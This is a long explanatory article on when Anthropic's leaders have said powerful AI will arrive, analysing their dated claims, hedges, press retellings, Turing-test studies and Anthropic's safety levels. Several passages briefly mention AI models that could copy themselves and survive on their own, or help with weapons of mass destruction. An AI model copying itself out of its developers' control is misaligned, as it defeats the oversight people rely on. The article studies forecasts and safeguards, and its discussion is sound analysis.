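# When Anthropic's leaders have said powerful AI will arrive, 2023 to 2026

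## What Anthropic's leaders mean by "powerful AI" and how to read a dated claim

Anthropic is an American artificial-intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that develops the Claude language models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). The company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the number of co-founders as seven. You On AI Field Guide's *Anthropic* page lists the other five as Tom Brown, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. Since 2023 Dario Amodei, joined at times by other co-founders, has repeatedly said in interviews, in writing and to governments when AI might match or exceed the most capable people.

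Outsiders take an interest in these dates partly because the founders see models before release. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei based his sense of the pace partly on "how even the next few months of models are shaping up". But the founders also have a large financial stake in when powerful AI arrives. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 and offered about 956 million shares of its own, worth roughly $79 billion before fees. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own successors. If that reading is right, a forecast that AI will soon build AI also describes the plan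 investors are buying into.

Anthropic also has a political interest in near dates, because they make legislation look urgent. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that powerful AI was probably close, while presenting legislative proposals that Anthropic meant to support with substantial money. He had raised part of the problem in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". None of this shows that the dates are wrong, and Anthropic has a reason to avoid bold forecasts too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business, so a run of badly missed dates would presumably hurt the company.

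### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei set out what he meant by "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and in January 2026 he repeated the definition almost word for word. He has in mind a model that probably resembles today's large language models, though it might use a different architecture, combine several models or come out of a different kind of training. It has these properties:

1. In pure intelligence it is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
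2. It has every interface available to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take them. It does all of this with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
3. It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and carries them out autonomously, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
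4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design equipment for its own use.
5. The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies. The model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow it down.
6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially tuned for particular work.

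Amodei's summary of the whole list is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A model must have all of these properties to qualify, so one that proves theorems but can't complete a week-long project does not. Some properties are easier to check than others, since a proof can be verified but critics may disagree about whether a novel is good. Autonomy can be measured roughly. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. That was far short of weeks of work, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a person. The requirement for millions of copies depends partly on hardware, and Amodei tied it to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. On a strict reading, then, a model could be intelligent enough in 2026 and still not qualify because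 there wasn't enough hardware to run millions of copies.

Amodei's shorthand for powerful AI is looser than his definition. In the January 2026 essay he also wrote of AI "better than humans at essentially everything" and AI "more capable than everyone", neither of which keeps the definition's limit to "most relevant fields". He also gave a date for AI that autonomously builds the next generation of AI, which is a different level of capability. And he asked readers to suppose that, in about 2027, 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere. That year is part of a thought experiment about national security, so quoting it as a forecast is a misreading.

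In August 2023, Amodei gave "two or three years" for a much less capable system than powerful AI, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He meant a model that a person could talk to for an hour or so and find "basically like a generally well educated human". Such a model would not have to outperform any expert or finish a long task alone. Amodei said in the same interview that beating the average person at everything would not be enough for AI research, which needs something that can substantially speed up the thousand best experts. His 2023 estimate and later dates for powerful AI therefore refer to different events, even where the years overlap.

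"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is a less useful threshold because people apply the term to very different systems. Patel told Amodei in 2023 that he would have called Claude 2 AGI if someone had described it to him in 2018, but that it now clearly seemed to him to fall short of human level. Amodei says he dislikes the term. Journalists often use it anyway, as in The Decoder's headline for its report on the October 2024 essay, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. The headline kept Amodei's warning that the wait could be much longer, but changed the threshold he was describing.

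### The scaling laws behind the dates

Amodei bases his dates on what AI researchers call scaling laws. As developers add computing power and training tasks, he writes, their models improve predictably at nearly every mental skill that researchers can measure. He and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern, and he says it has held for about a decade. He told Patel in 2023 that there was still no satisfying explanation for it. Researchers can predict a model's average error in guessing the next piece of text well, sometimes to several significant figures. They are much worse at predicting when a specific ability, such as arithmetic, will appear. Amodei compared this to the weather, where averages are predictable but a particular day is not. Predicting a date for powerful AI therefore also requires a judgment about when steady improvement will bring a model to a specific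 level of ability.

### Reading a dated claim

Once the threshold is clear, the next thing to settle is which stretch of the calendar the speaker means. A calendar date such as "2026" stays where it is. A relative date such as "two years" has to be added to the month in which the person said it, so "one to two years" in January 2026 means January 2027 to January 2028. The arithmetic is trivial but it matters, because relative dates move whenever somebody repeats them. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", a year that was then between 15 and 26 months away. In January 2026 he wrote that, as he had said in the earlier essay, it could be "as little as 1–2 years away". As a paraphrase of the old sentence on the day he first published it, that is fair. Read from January 2026, it points to 2027 at the earliest. (Dividing the months a date has moved by the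 months that have passed gives a slip rate, which is 0 for a date that held and 1 for one that stayed equally far away.)

Someone who says "two years" in conversation rarely means exactly 24 months, and "by 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, so a shift of a month or two between claims means little.

Claims also differ in whether they give an earliest date, a latest date, or both. "As early as 2026" gives only an earliest date, so an arrival before 2026 would contradict it but a late one would not. "2026 or 2027" gives both, and would be wrong if powerful AI arrived before January 2026 or after December 2027. "No later than 2030" gives only a latest date. The latest date is the most useful part of a claim for checking forecasts.

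The strength of a claim also depends on its verb. "Could" means only that the event is possible, whether the chance is 5% or 60%. "Expect" means the speaker thinks the event more likely than not, and "will" expresses no doubt. A stated probability is better than any of these verbs, but Amodei often gives his in words. In the January 2026 essay he saw "a strong chance it could be very soon", which contains two hedges, and he went on to assume "a decent chance" of arrival in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. He clearly gives the longer period the higher probability, but the exact numbers are unclear, and one careful reader could take "decent" to mean 25% while another takes it to mean 50%.

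Many of the claims are also conditional. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said powerful AI is likely if "these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer". In 2023 he excluded the case in which companies or governments slow development for safety. If a condition fails, the forecast no longer applies, which is different from being wrong. This is a reasonable way to talk about an uncertain future, but it can also protect a forecaster. "If scaling continues" is particularly hard to test, because a disappointing year can always count as evidence that the condition failed, unless someone has said beforehand what continued scaling would look like.

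Retellings tend to drop hedges. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away but could also be "considerably further out". Fortune (2026) reported that such systems "may materialize as soon as" the next one to two years, which preserves both the uncertainty and the earliest date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the same passage as a strong belief that "within a year or two, we will face" the country of geniuses. This changes "could" to "will" and treats the earliest date as the latest. A reader who knew only the Axios version would judge Amodei on a claim he had explicitly declined to make.

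Suppose the head of an imaginary laboratory says in March 2025, "If scaling continues, there's a 70% chance that in two to three years AI will do everything a good chemist does at a computer."

| Part of the claim | In the invented sentence | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Everything a good chemist does at a computer | One profession, well short of powerful AI |
| Type of date | Relative: "two to three years" | Count from March 2025 |
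| Window | March 2027 to March 2028 | Both an earliest and a latest date |
| Verb | "Will" | A prediction, softened by the probability |
| Probability | 70% | About three in ten such claims should fail |
| Condition | Scaling continues | No score if, say, governments cap training in 2026 |

If AI reaches the threshold in June 2027, the forecast has come true. If it still falls short in April 2028 and scaling has continued, the forecast has missed, although one miss at 70% is little evidence of how good a forecaster she is. If she repeats the same sentence in March 2026, the window becomes March 2028 to March 2029, so her forecast has slipped by a year even though the wording hasn't changed. A headline such as "AI to replace chemists by 2027" would omit the probability and the condition, and would change the threshold from doing a chemist's computer work to taking a chemist's job.

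### Arrival and economic effects

That last swap is common, and Amodei has tried to guard against it. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he says that even if powerful AI is one to two years away "in a technical sense", many of its consequences for society may take a few years longer. This delay reconciles his forecast that AI may be more capable than everyone in one to two years with his forecast that it will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five. Counted from January 2026, the first period ends in January 2028 and the second in January 2031.

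Amodei had given reasons for the delay earlier. *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. The essay argues that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and hardware to be ready. Such a country might lack data, as particle physicists do today, or face systems too chaotic to predict much further ahead than we can now. Laws, clinical trials, people's habits and physics would also hold it back. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, but not physical laws. In 2023 he had told Patel that a company with a chatbot that could in principle do a customer-service job might still need a good deal of time to work out how to fit it into the business.

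So the state of the labor market in 2028 would not by itself show whether powerful AI had arrived. The market could look ordinary even if it had, and AI well below the threshold could put many people out of work. Somebody would have to test models against the six properties in Amodei's definition, but there is no agreed test and nobody has been designated to judge the results.

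## 2023: "two or three years" to a generally educated human

In March 2023 Anthropic was still talking about a decade. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay posted on 8 March to explain why the company existed, said that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that this impact could "start to arrive soon – perhaps in the coming decade". The summary at the top added that simple extrapolations suggested AI would become far more capable over those ten years, "possibly equaling or exceeding human level performance at most intellectual tasks".

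The decade, counted from the day of posting, runs to March 2033, so the claim is still open. A system that met the "most intellectual tasks" standard would be closer to powerful AI than to the system Amodei described that August, although Anthropic left open whether future systems would act independently or only produce information for people.

The company gave two main reasons. First, the computing power that went into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and training them still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers had room to keep going. Second, several obstacles that had looked like possible "walls" in 2019, such as logical reasoning, had since fallen. Anthropic conceded that almost everyone who had ever believed they were working on one of history's biggest developments had been wrong, "often laughably so". It said its own picture might be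 "completely wrongheaded" and biased by its work on AI. It still thought the picture "more likely than not", which means odds above even on rapid progress in general, but it gave no probability for the decade.

### The August interview

Amodei recorded his interview with Patel the week after he testified to the US Senate. During a discussion of whether AI would speed up its own development, Patel asked him to estimate "when we get something kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. For the modest one described earlier, a model that seems like a generally well-educated human in an hour or so of conversation, he said, "I think that could happen in two or three years."

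He immediately added that he suspected such a model would not yet be existentially dangerous, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. It might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change how the economy works. He said those thresholds could come "at various times after that", and he found the picture "a little murky" beyond the first one.

He had been bolder a few minutes earlier. Patel had asked whether models might be superhuman at valuable tasks for years while staying below humans at others, and Amodei answered with a list of thresholds that worry people for different reasons: an alignment disaster, misuse to make weapons of mass destruction, AI taking over research from humans, and AI doing what the average person does in the economy. "I suspect they will all come within a few years," he said. He presumably meant that AI would become capable of these things, since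 it would be odd in context to predict the disasters themselves. If "a few" means three to five, that puts them between August 2026 and August 2028. The two passages are compatible, but someone who read only the later one would think Amodei expected AI to be good at conversation and wouldn't commit himself further. The earlier one suggests he expected nearly everything by about 2028.

Amodei gave no calculation to support his estimate of two or three years. He said that Claude felt like an intern in most areas and was better than anyone at Anthropic in a few. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold while chips and algorithms also improved. He didn't think a shortage of training data would be an obstacle, but he declined to explain why.

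He also gave reasons to doubt his forecast. He said progress could "hit a wall tomorrow", though that would surprise him. In 2020 he had thought that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, already grasped most of the essence of language, so more scaling might not be the best way forward. Scaling then brought more progress than he had expected. He had also once pictured intelligence as a single scale on which the least and most gifted humans sit close together, but by 2023 he no longer did. Models were reaching human level at different times for different skills. They were close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but still made silly mistakes in simple proofs. This makes his threshold of a "generally educated human" fuzzy, because a model will be better than an educated person at some skills and worse at others, and someone has to decide when the average is close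 enough.

He thought the main thing that could prevent it was a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. The week before, he had told the senators that rigorous safety tests might substantially slow AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". The August claim was therefore a forecast of what would happen if nobody intervened. The exception never applied, because his own call for the industry to slow down came in September 2026, after the three years had ended.

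### The Senate testimony on biological misuse

The other "two to three years" forecast that summer was about AI's risks. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and dated 25 July 2023, sorts these risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and defines the medium term as two to three years. Amodei's main medium-term concern was that AI could help people misuse biology, which Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts. They found that the models of the day could supply some of the specialized knowledge needed for such misuse, but only incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI could supply all of it, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

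Amodei hedged his date, which applied to what models could do. He did not predict an attack. More importantly, he was describing models without adequate safeguards, and he was asking Congress to help make sure that safeguards existed.

Amodei gave more of the arithmetic in his testimony than in the interview. He proposed measuring the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, which compounds to between about 30 and 8,000 times over two to three years. These figures don't measure which skills a model will have, so the "straightforward extrapolation" he offered the senators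 still depended on his judgment about what the extra computing would make possible.

He made a broader claim for the same period, that AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines". This is almost impossible to score, because he said only "may" and gave no measure of an extraordinary insight. It does show how high his expectations were a week before he talked to Patel about AI conversing like a well-educated human.

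At the hearing itself, Amodei also gave a vaguer date for AI that acts on its own. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator Richard Blumenthal suggesting that all the witnesses saw superhuman AI as "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei qualified that date, keeping two to three years for the biological risks but putting the risks from truly autonomous models further off, though perhaps not by "a whole, whole lot". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who testified beside him, gave a much wider range for human-level AI, from a few years to a couple of decades.

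Some press coverage simplified this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with a warning that AI was "much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence", but Amodei's written testimony includes no date for that. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* limited the forecast to biology but changed "two to three years" to "as little as two years", which gives the earliest date correctly but omits the latest.

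Patel raised the example of GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI had held back in 2019, when Amodei worked there, for fear of misuse. He suggested that this fear now looked laughable and asked why anyone should believe the new one. Amodei answered that the researchers had openly described the GPT-2 decision as an experiment, and that he had far more evidence in 2023 because he had watched many abilities go from rare flukes to routine. He said there was a substantial risk that models would be there in two or three years, but he wouldn't call it 100%: "It could be 50-50."

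Three minutes earlier he had sounded surer, saying the trend showed "every sign" that in two or three years "we're going to have a real problem". The 50-50 estimate is the better guide to his view because he gave it when directly challenged about his confidence. It applies only to the biology claim, and he gave no probability for his prediction about a model that could converse like a generally educated human.

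### Other dates from 2023

Two weeks before the hearing, Amodei had given a looser version of the biology claim at a conference in Utah. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) quotes him as saying that "in a couple years", as models improved at science and engineering, people could do very bad things with them that had not been possible before. When he wrote to the Senate, he said "two to three" years, though both phrases are approximate. At the conference, he gave no date for AI that humans could not control, saying only that it would not happen "tomorrow".

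Anthropic's leaders made few predictions in autumn 2023 that can be checked against a date. The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023), an interview released on 6 October, is subtitled "AI Predictions Through 2030", and its outline lists separate segments on predictions for 2024, Amodei's dislike of the term AGI and the probability of catastrophe. The number that circulated that month was his estimate of that probability. Newcomer, a technology newsletter, quoted him as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. He had said 10% or 20% in Utah. Neither figure is a forecast of timing, since someone could hold it whether they expected powerful AI in three years or in thirty.

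In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, returned to the March wording, telling senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan 2023) that AI's large impact could begin soon, "perhaps in the coming decade". Read strictly, the end of the decade had moved back nine months in nine months, a slip rate of 1. That hardly matters with a window so wide, and he was probably reusing the company's standard text. But the statement shows that Anthropic saw no conflict between a decade and Amodei's two or three years. The decade was for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and the shorter period was for good conversation, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company's forecast had dropped from ten years to three between March and August.

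### Conversation with a generally educated human

"Two or three years" from the interview would be August 2025 to August 2026. Patel restated the claim as a test when he asked why a model that could "pass a Turing Test for an educated person" would not transform the economy. Amodei answered without objecting to the paraphrase. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

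The best-known modern version of the Turing test came out in March 2025, five months before the window opened. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes on a split screen with two witnesses, one human and one AI, and then chose the one who seemed human. A model that interrogators could not tell from a human would be chosen half the time.

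The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, each with and without instructions to play a character. For comparison, they included an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was there to check that the interrogators weren't just guessing, since guessers would have picked it as the human half the time. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

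| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Each percentage is the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the human. When GPT-4.5 played its character, interrogators in both groups took it for the human significantly more often than the real people it competed against.

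This result may not closely match what Amodei had in mind. Jones and Bergen told the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, not a generally well-educated human. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36%. Still, the instructions changed how the model wrote without making it more able, and Amodei's threshold seems to be about ability. The interrogators also rarely tested what education would help with. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Knowledge could even make a witness seem less human, and some of the most accurate verdicts were about witnesses who didn't know something "that any AI should know". A model can therefore fail a Turing test by knowing too much, which would not be evidence against Amodei's forecast.

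The games' short length is a more serious problem. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, whereas Amodei spoke of an hour or so. An hour gives a model far more chances to contradict itself or lose track of the conversation. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's five-minute figure came from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his standard for the test. The same paper describes a much larger game, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who had a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

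Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran a Turing test in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were correct in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, and the model met the passing standard the researchers had set in advance. But 36 games are too few to rule out that judges can spot the machine noticeably more often than not.

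*Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations and found that listeners rarely mistook them for people. Listeners judged real speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but judged none of the eleven systems to be human more than 38% of the time in either language. The claim that AI had become indistinguishable from people therefore did not hold for speech. If "talk to it" is taken literally, the threshold was arguably still out of reach in February 2026, but that reading seems too strict. Talking to a chatbot in 2023 mostly meant typing, and Amodei was describing what a model could do, not how its voice sounded.

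Patel, who had asked the original question, reminded Amodei of the forecast in a second interview, *Dario Amodei*, in early 2026 and told him, "You were right." He remembered the forecast as firmer than it had been, with "we should expect" in place of "could happen" and "hard to tell them apart" in place of "basically like". He was disappointed, though, because he had assumed that a system like that would automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't.

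That disappointment applies to Patel's assumption, because Amodei had said in 2023 that a model at this level might not change the economy much. Amodei's forecast looks right for the threshold he chose, though a forecast that something "could happen" is hard to get wrong. By the time the window opened, or perhaps a little earlier, models could hold a typed conversation at roughly the level of an educated person, although none of these experiments shows this for a full hour.

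### The biological safeguards of May 2025

The Senate claim's window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Two months before it opened, Anthropic announced that it had put its new model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May 2025. The protections are meant to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop anyone from stealing the model. Automated filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy the model out of Anthropic's computers.

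Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 about 22 months after Amodei made his forecast, but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The decision alone therefore doesn't show that the forecast came true. Anthropic's policy requires the protections when a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability, or when the company cannot show that the model is far enough below that level. The policy also lets Anthropic apply them early as a precaution, and the company said it had done so here, partly to practice using them before it needed to. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model fell short of the defined level.

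The model before it, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the protections. But Anthropic's longer report on the decision, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described an "increasing risk" that upcoming models would reach the threshold. So by May 2025 Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out the danger that Amodei had described. That fits his forecast quite well, since he had said "substantial risk" and 50-50, but does not confirm it. Anthropic was also judging its own chief executive's prediction, using its own tests and threshold.

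The claim is even harder to settle because the forecast in Amodei's testimony applied only to models without proper guardrails, and from May 2025 Anthropic's most capable model had them. If no attack followed, the forecast could still have been right, because the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried. To check it, biosecurity experts would have to measure how much a model helps with its safeguards switched off, and compare that with all the missing knowledge Amodei described in 2023. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about his judgment, because a forecast of even odds fits either outcome equally well.

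## 2024: "as early as 2026"

In 2023 Amodei gave his forecasts as a number of years from the day he was speaking. In 2024 he began to name calendar years, first for when AI might reach certain levels of danger and, by the autumn, for a far more capable kind of AI. He gave the forecasts about danger in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, released on 12 April as The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024).

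### Years for the safety levels

Anthropic sorts its models by AI safety level (ASL), a scale similar to the biosafety levels of virology laboratories. ASL-3 covers models that make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks do, or that show a little autonomy. ASL-4 covers models that could strengthen a country's military or come close to copying themselves and surviving on their own.

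Amodei told Klein that the ASL-4 dangers could arrive between 2025 and 2028. The range appears in This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, which summarizes an article by the technology site Futurism. It spans four years and began less than nine months after the interview.

ASL-4 is a different threshold from powerful AI. A model could help an army a great deal without being able to write a good novel or run as millions of copies. Anthropic had also not formally specified ASL-4 when Amodei dated it. He explained later that year that the company's policy was to leave ASL-4 unspecified until it had reached ASL-3, which he thought wise because the details were so hard to get right. That may be sensible for safety planning, but it makes the forecast hard to score. In November 2026 Anthropic came close to settling part of the question. According to FutureSearch,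 which publishes forecasts, the company stated in a filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research and development. Anthropic based that on expected progress and overall acceleration, not on anything it had observed its current models do, so FutureSearch treats the filing as a strong precursor to a formal ASL-4-type decision.

Futurism reported in an April 2024 headline that AI models could be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" by "next year". The headline kept the "could" and gave the earliest date, 2025, correctly. But it left out the other three years of the range, so readers couldn't tell that 2028 fitted the claim just as well.

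Someone recommended the interview to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz as "unhinged", quoting Amodei's expectations for AI's abilities. But in *AI 60 Oh the Humanity* (2024), Mowshowitz thought Amodei was far too calm for someone who expected more to happen, and sooner, than Mowshowitz himself did.

Amodei discussed the levels again that November on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Fridman asked for timelines for both ASL-3 and ASL-4. Amodei said the subject was "hotly debated within the company" and gave dates only for ASL-3. He said he would not be at all surprised to see it in 2025, thought 2024 was still possible, and would be "very, very surprised if it was 2030".

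The stricter protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 fit the middle of that answer, but they don't settle it, because Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. Traders on a prediction market disagreed over this point. Their question, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, had a deadline of the end of 2025. After the May announcement, one participant prepared to resolve it as a yes, but another objected that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that its model was ASL-3.

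### The timing sentence in *Machines of Loving Grace*

In October 2024, Amodei wrote of powerful AI, "I think it could come as early as 2026 ..." His earlier forecast was for a model that could hold a conversation like a well-educated person. This one was for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks.

The earliest dates in the two forecasts are only five months apart, but they are for different events. "Two or three years" from August 2023 begins in August 2025, and "as early as 2026" begins in January 2026. If anything, Amodei had brought the harder event closer. In 2023 he had found the picture beyond good conversation "a little murky", and in 2024 he put a year on something well beyond that. But he had also suspected in 2023 that several more worrying abilities would all arrive within a few years, so he may not have changed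 his mind much and may just have become more willing to name a year.

The sentence gives only an earliest date, so it is not a forecast that powerful AI will arrive in 2026. Someone who expected it in 2040 could honestly have written the same sentence. Only an arrival before January 2026 would have contradicted it, and in that month Amodei was still describing powerful AI as something in the future. The claim therefore held, but that is very little evidence of how well he forecasts.

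He also did not argue for the year, which takes up one sentence in an essay of about 15,000 words. Just before that sentence, he called the question of "when (or if)" powerful AI will arrive a huge topic that could fill a separate essay, and he acknowledged that many people doubted it would come soon or at all. Just after it, he set the question aside and assumed for the rest of the essay that powerful AI would come "reasonably soon".

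Many readers still took the date as the news. Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions* said that Amodei "confidently predicts" a radically optimistic future, which could "begin to unfold as early as 2026". The article kept his "could" and "as early as" but left out the second half of his sentence, and "confidently" fits poorly with an essay in which he warned that everything in it "could very easily be wrong". The article also described AI becoming smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "at everything", where Amodei had written "most relevant fields".

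The Decoder, which had kept the warning about a longer wait in its headline, interpreted it in the article as an admission that Amodei had no clear timeline either. That seems slightly too strong. A person can have a view about the earliest plausible date without having one about the most likely date, and Amodei estimated the most likely date a month later. The Decoder also pointed out that Anthropic was looking for investors when the essay appeared.

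Anthropic itself later made the sentence firmer. In March 2025 it cited the essay to the White House for an expectation of late 2026 or early 2027, in a passage quoted by Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

### From high school to PhD

The reasoning that the essay left out came in the Fridman interview. Fridman went through the definition of powerful AI, asked when it would arrive and pressed for "numbers on the table". (He put the intelligence requirement as "every relevant discipline", a little stronger than the essay's "most", and Amodei let it pass.) After saying that he was not at all confident, Amodei made an argument with three steps:

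1. In 2022 the best models were at about the level of a high school student. In 2023 they were at undergraduate level, and in 2024 they were "starting to get to PhD level".
2. Models still lacked some of the abilities of a person working at a computer, but developers were adding them. Image generation had arrived, and so had computer use, in which Claude looks at pictures of a screen and decides where to click and what to type.
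3. If you "eyeball the rate" of improvement and assume that it continues, powerful AI arrives by 2026 or 2027.

Earlier in the conversation, Amodei had cited progress on SWE-bench, a collection of real software-engineering tasks. The best score at the beginning of 2024 was 3% or 4%, and ten months later Anthropic's newest model solved about 50% of the tasks. He guessed that models would reach 90% in another year, perhaps sooner. He saw similar progress in graduate-level mathematics, physics and biology with models such as OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. If the trend continued, he said, models would exceed the highest professional level "within a few years".

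He also described the spending he expected to sustain the trend. He guessed that the leading companies were working at a scale of $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. That would rise to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and by 2027 companies would want to build computing clusters costing $100 billion. He thought all of this would happen.

Amodei's best guess was somewhat later than 2026 or 2027. Right after giving those years, he said, "I don't fully believe the straight line extrapolation." He thought the most likely outcome was "some mild delay" relative to it, though he didn't know how long the delay would be and thought arrival on schedule was also possible. If a mild delay means about a year, his central estimate in November 2024 was 2027 or 2028. That is consistent with the October sentence, which gave 2026 as the earliest date, but it is later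 than most people would infer from a quotation of the two years alone.

He also would not rule out a very long wait. There were "still worlds where it doesn't happen in a hundred years", he said, although the number of those worlds was falling fast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying around the same time that he could tell a story in which things get blocked for 100 years, "but I would certainly bet in favor of this decade". This came closer to giving a latest date. A bet in favor implies a probability above one half, so the headline, which said AI was "likely" to be smarter than humans this decade, represented his view fairly.

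### What the opening clip left out

Amodei told Fridman that if he named the years, people on Twitter would spend the next two years repeating "that this is definitely when I think it's going to happen". He also expected whoever cut the clips to remove the warning he had just given.

The episode opens with a short selection of highlights. The first is this answer, with most of the hedges edited out.

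| Part of Amodei's answer | Opening clip |
|---|---|
| He is "not at all confident" | Cut |
| High school, undergraduate and PhD levels in successive years | Kept |
| People can quibble about which tasks, and some abilities are missing | Kept |
| The method is "totally unscientific" | Cut |
| Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 | Kept |
| Developers could run out of data | Cut |
| They might fail to build large enough clusters | Cut |
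| A disaster in Taiwan could cut the supply of chips | Cut |
| He doesn't fully believe the straight line | Cut |
| A mild delay is most likely | Cut |
| It might not happen for 100 years | Kept |
| Few convincing obstacles remain | Kept |
| It is not "a scientific prediction" | Cut |
| Scaling laws are regularities, not laws of the universe, and he is not certain they will continue | Cut |

The editor kept Amodei's most extreme caveat, the one about a hundred years, so the clip isn't simply hype. But the most important cuts are his disbelief in the straight line and his mention of a mild delay. Without them, a calculation that he went on to discount sounds like his forecast.

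### How well the extrapolation holds up

Amodei himself called his method unscientific, so it would be unfair to criticize it as a bad model. Still, it is the fullest public reasoning he gave for the dates that year, and people have repeated the dates much more often than the reasoning.

Amodei's extrapolation has very few data points. Three levels in three years give two intervals, and "starting to get to" suggests that the second was incomplete. He projected two or three years ahead, at least as long as the period those levels cover. He didn't say what the levels after PhD are, or how many lie between a new PhD and powerful AI. At one level a year, two more levels would give 2026 and five would give 2029, and his argument provides no basis for choosing between them.

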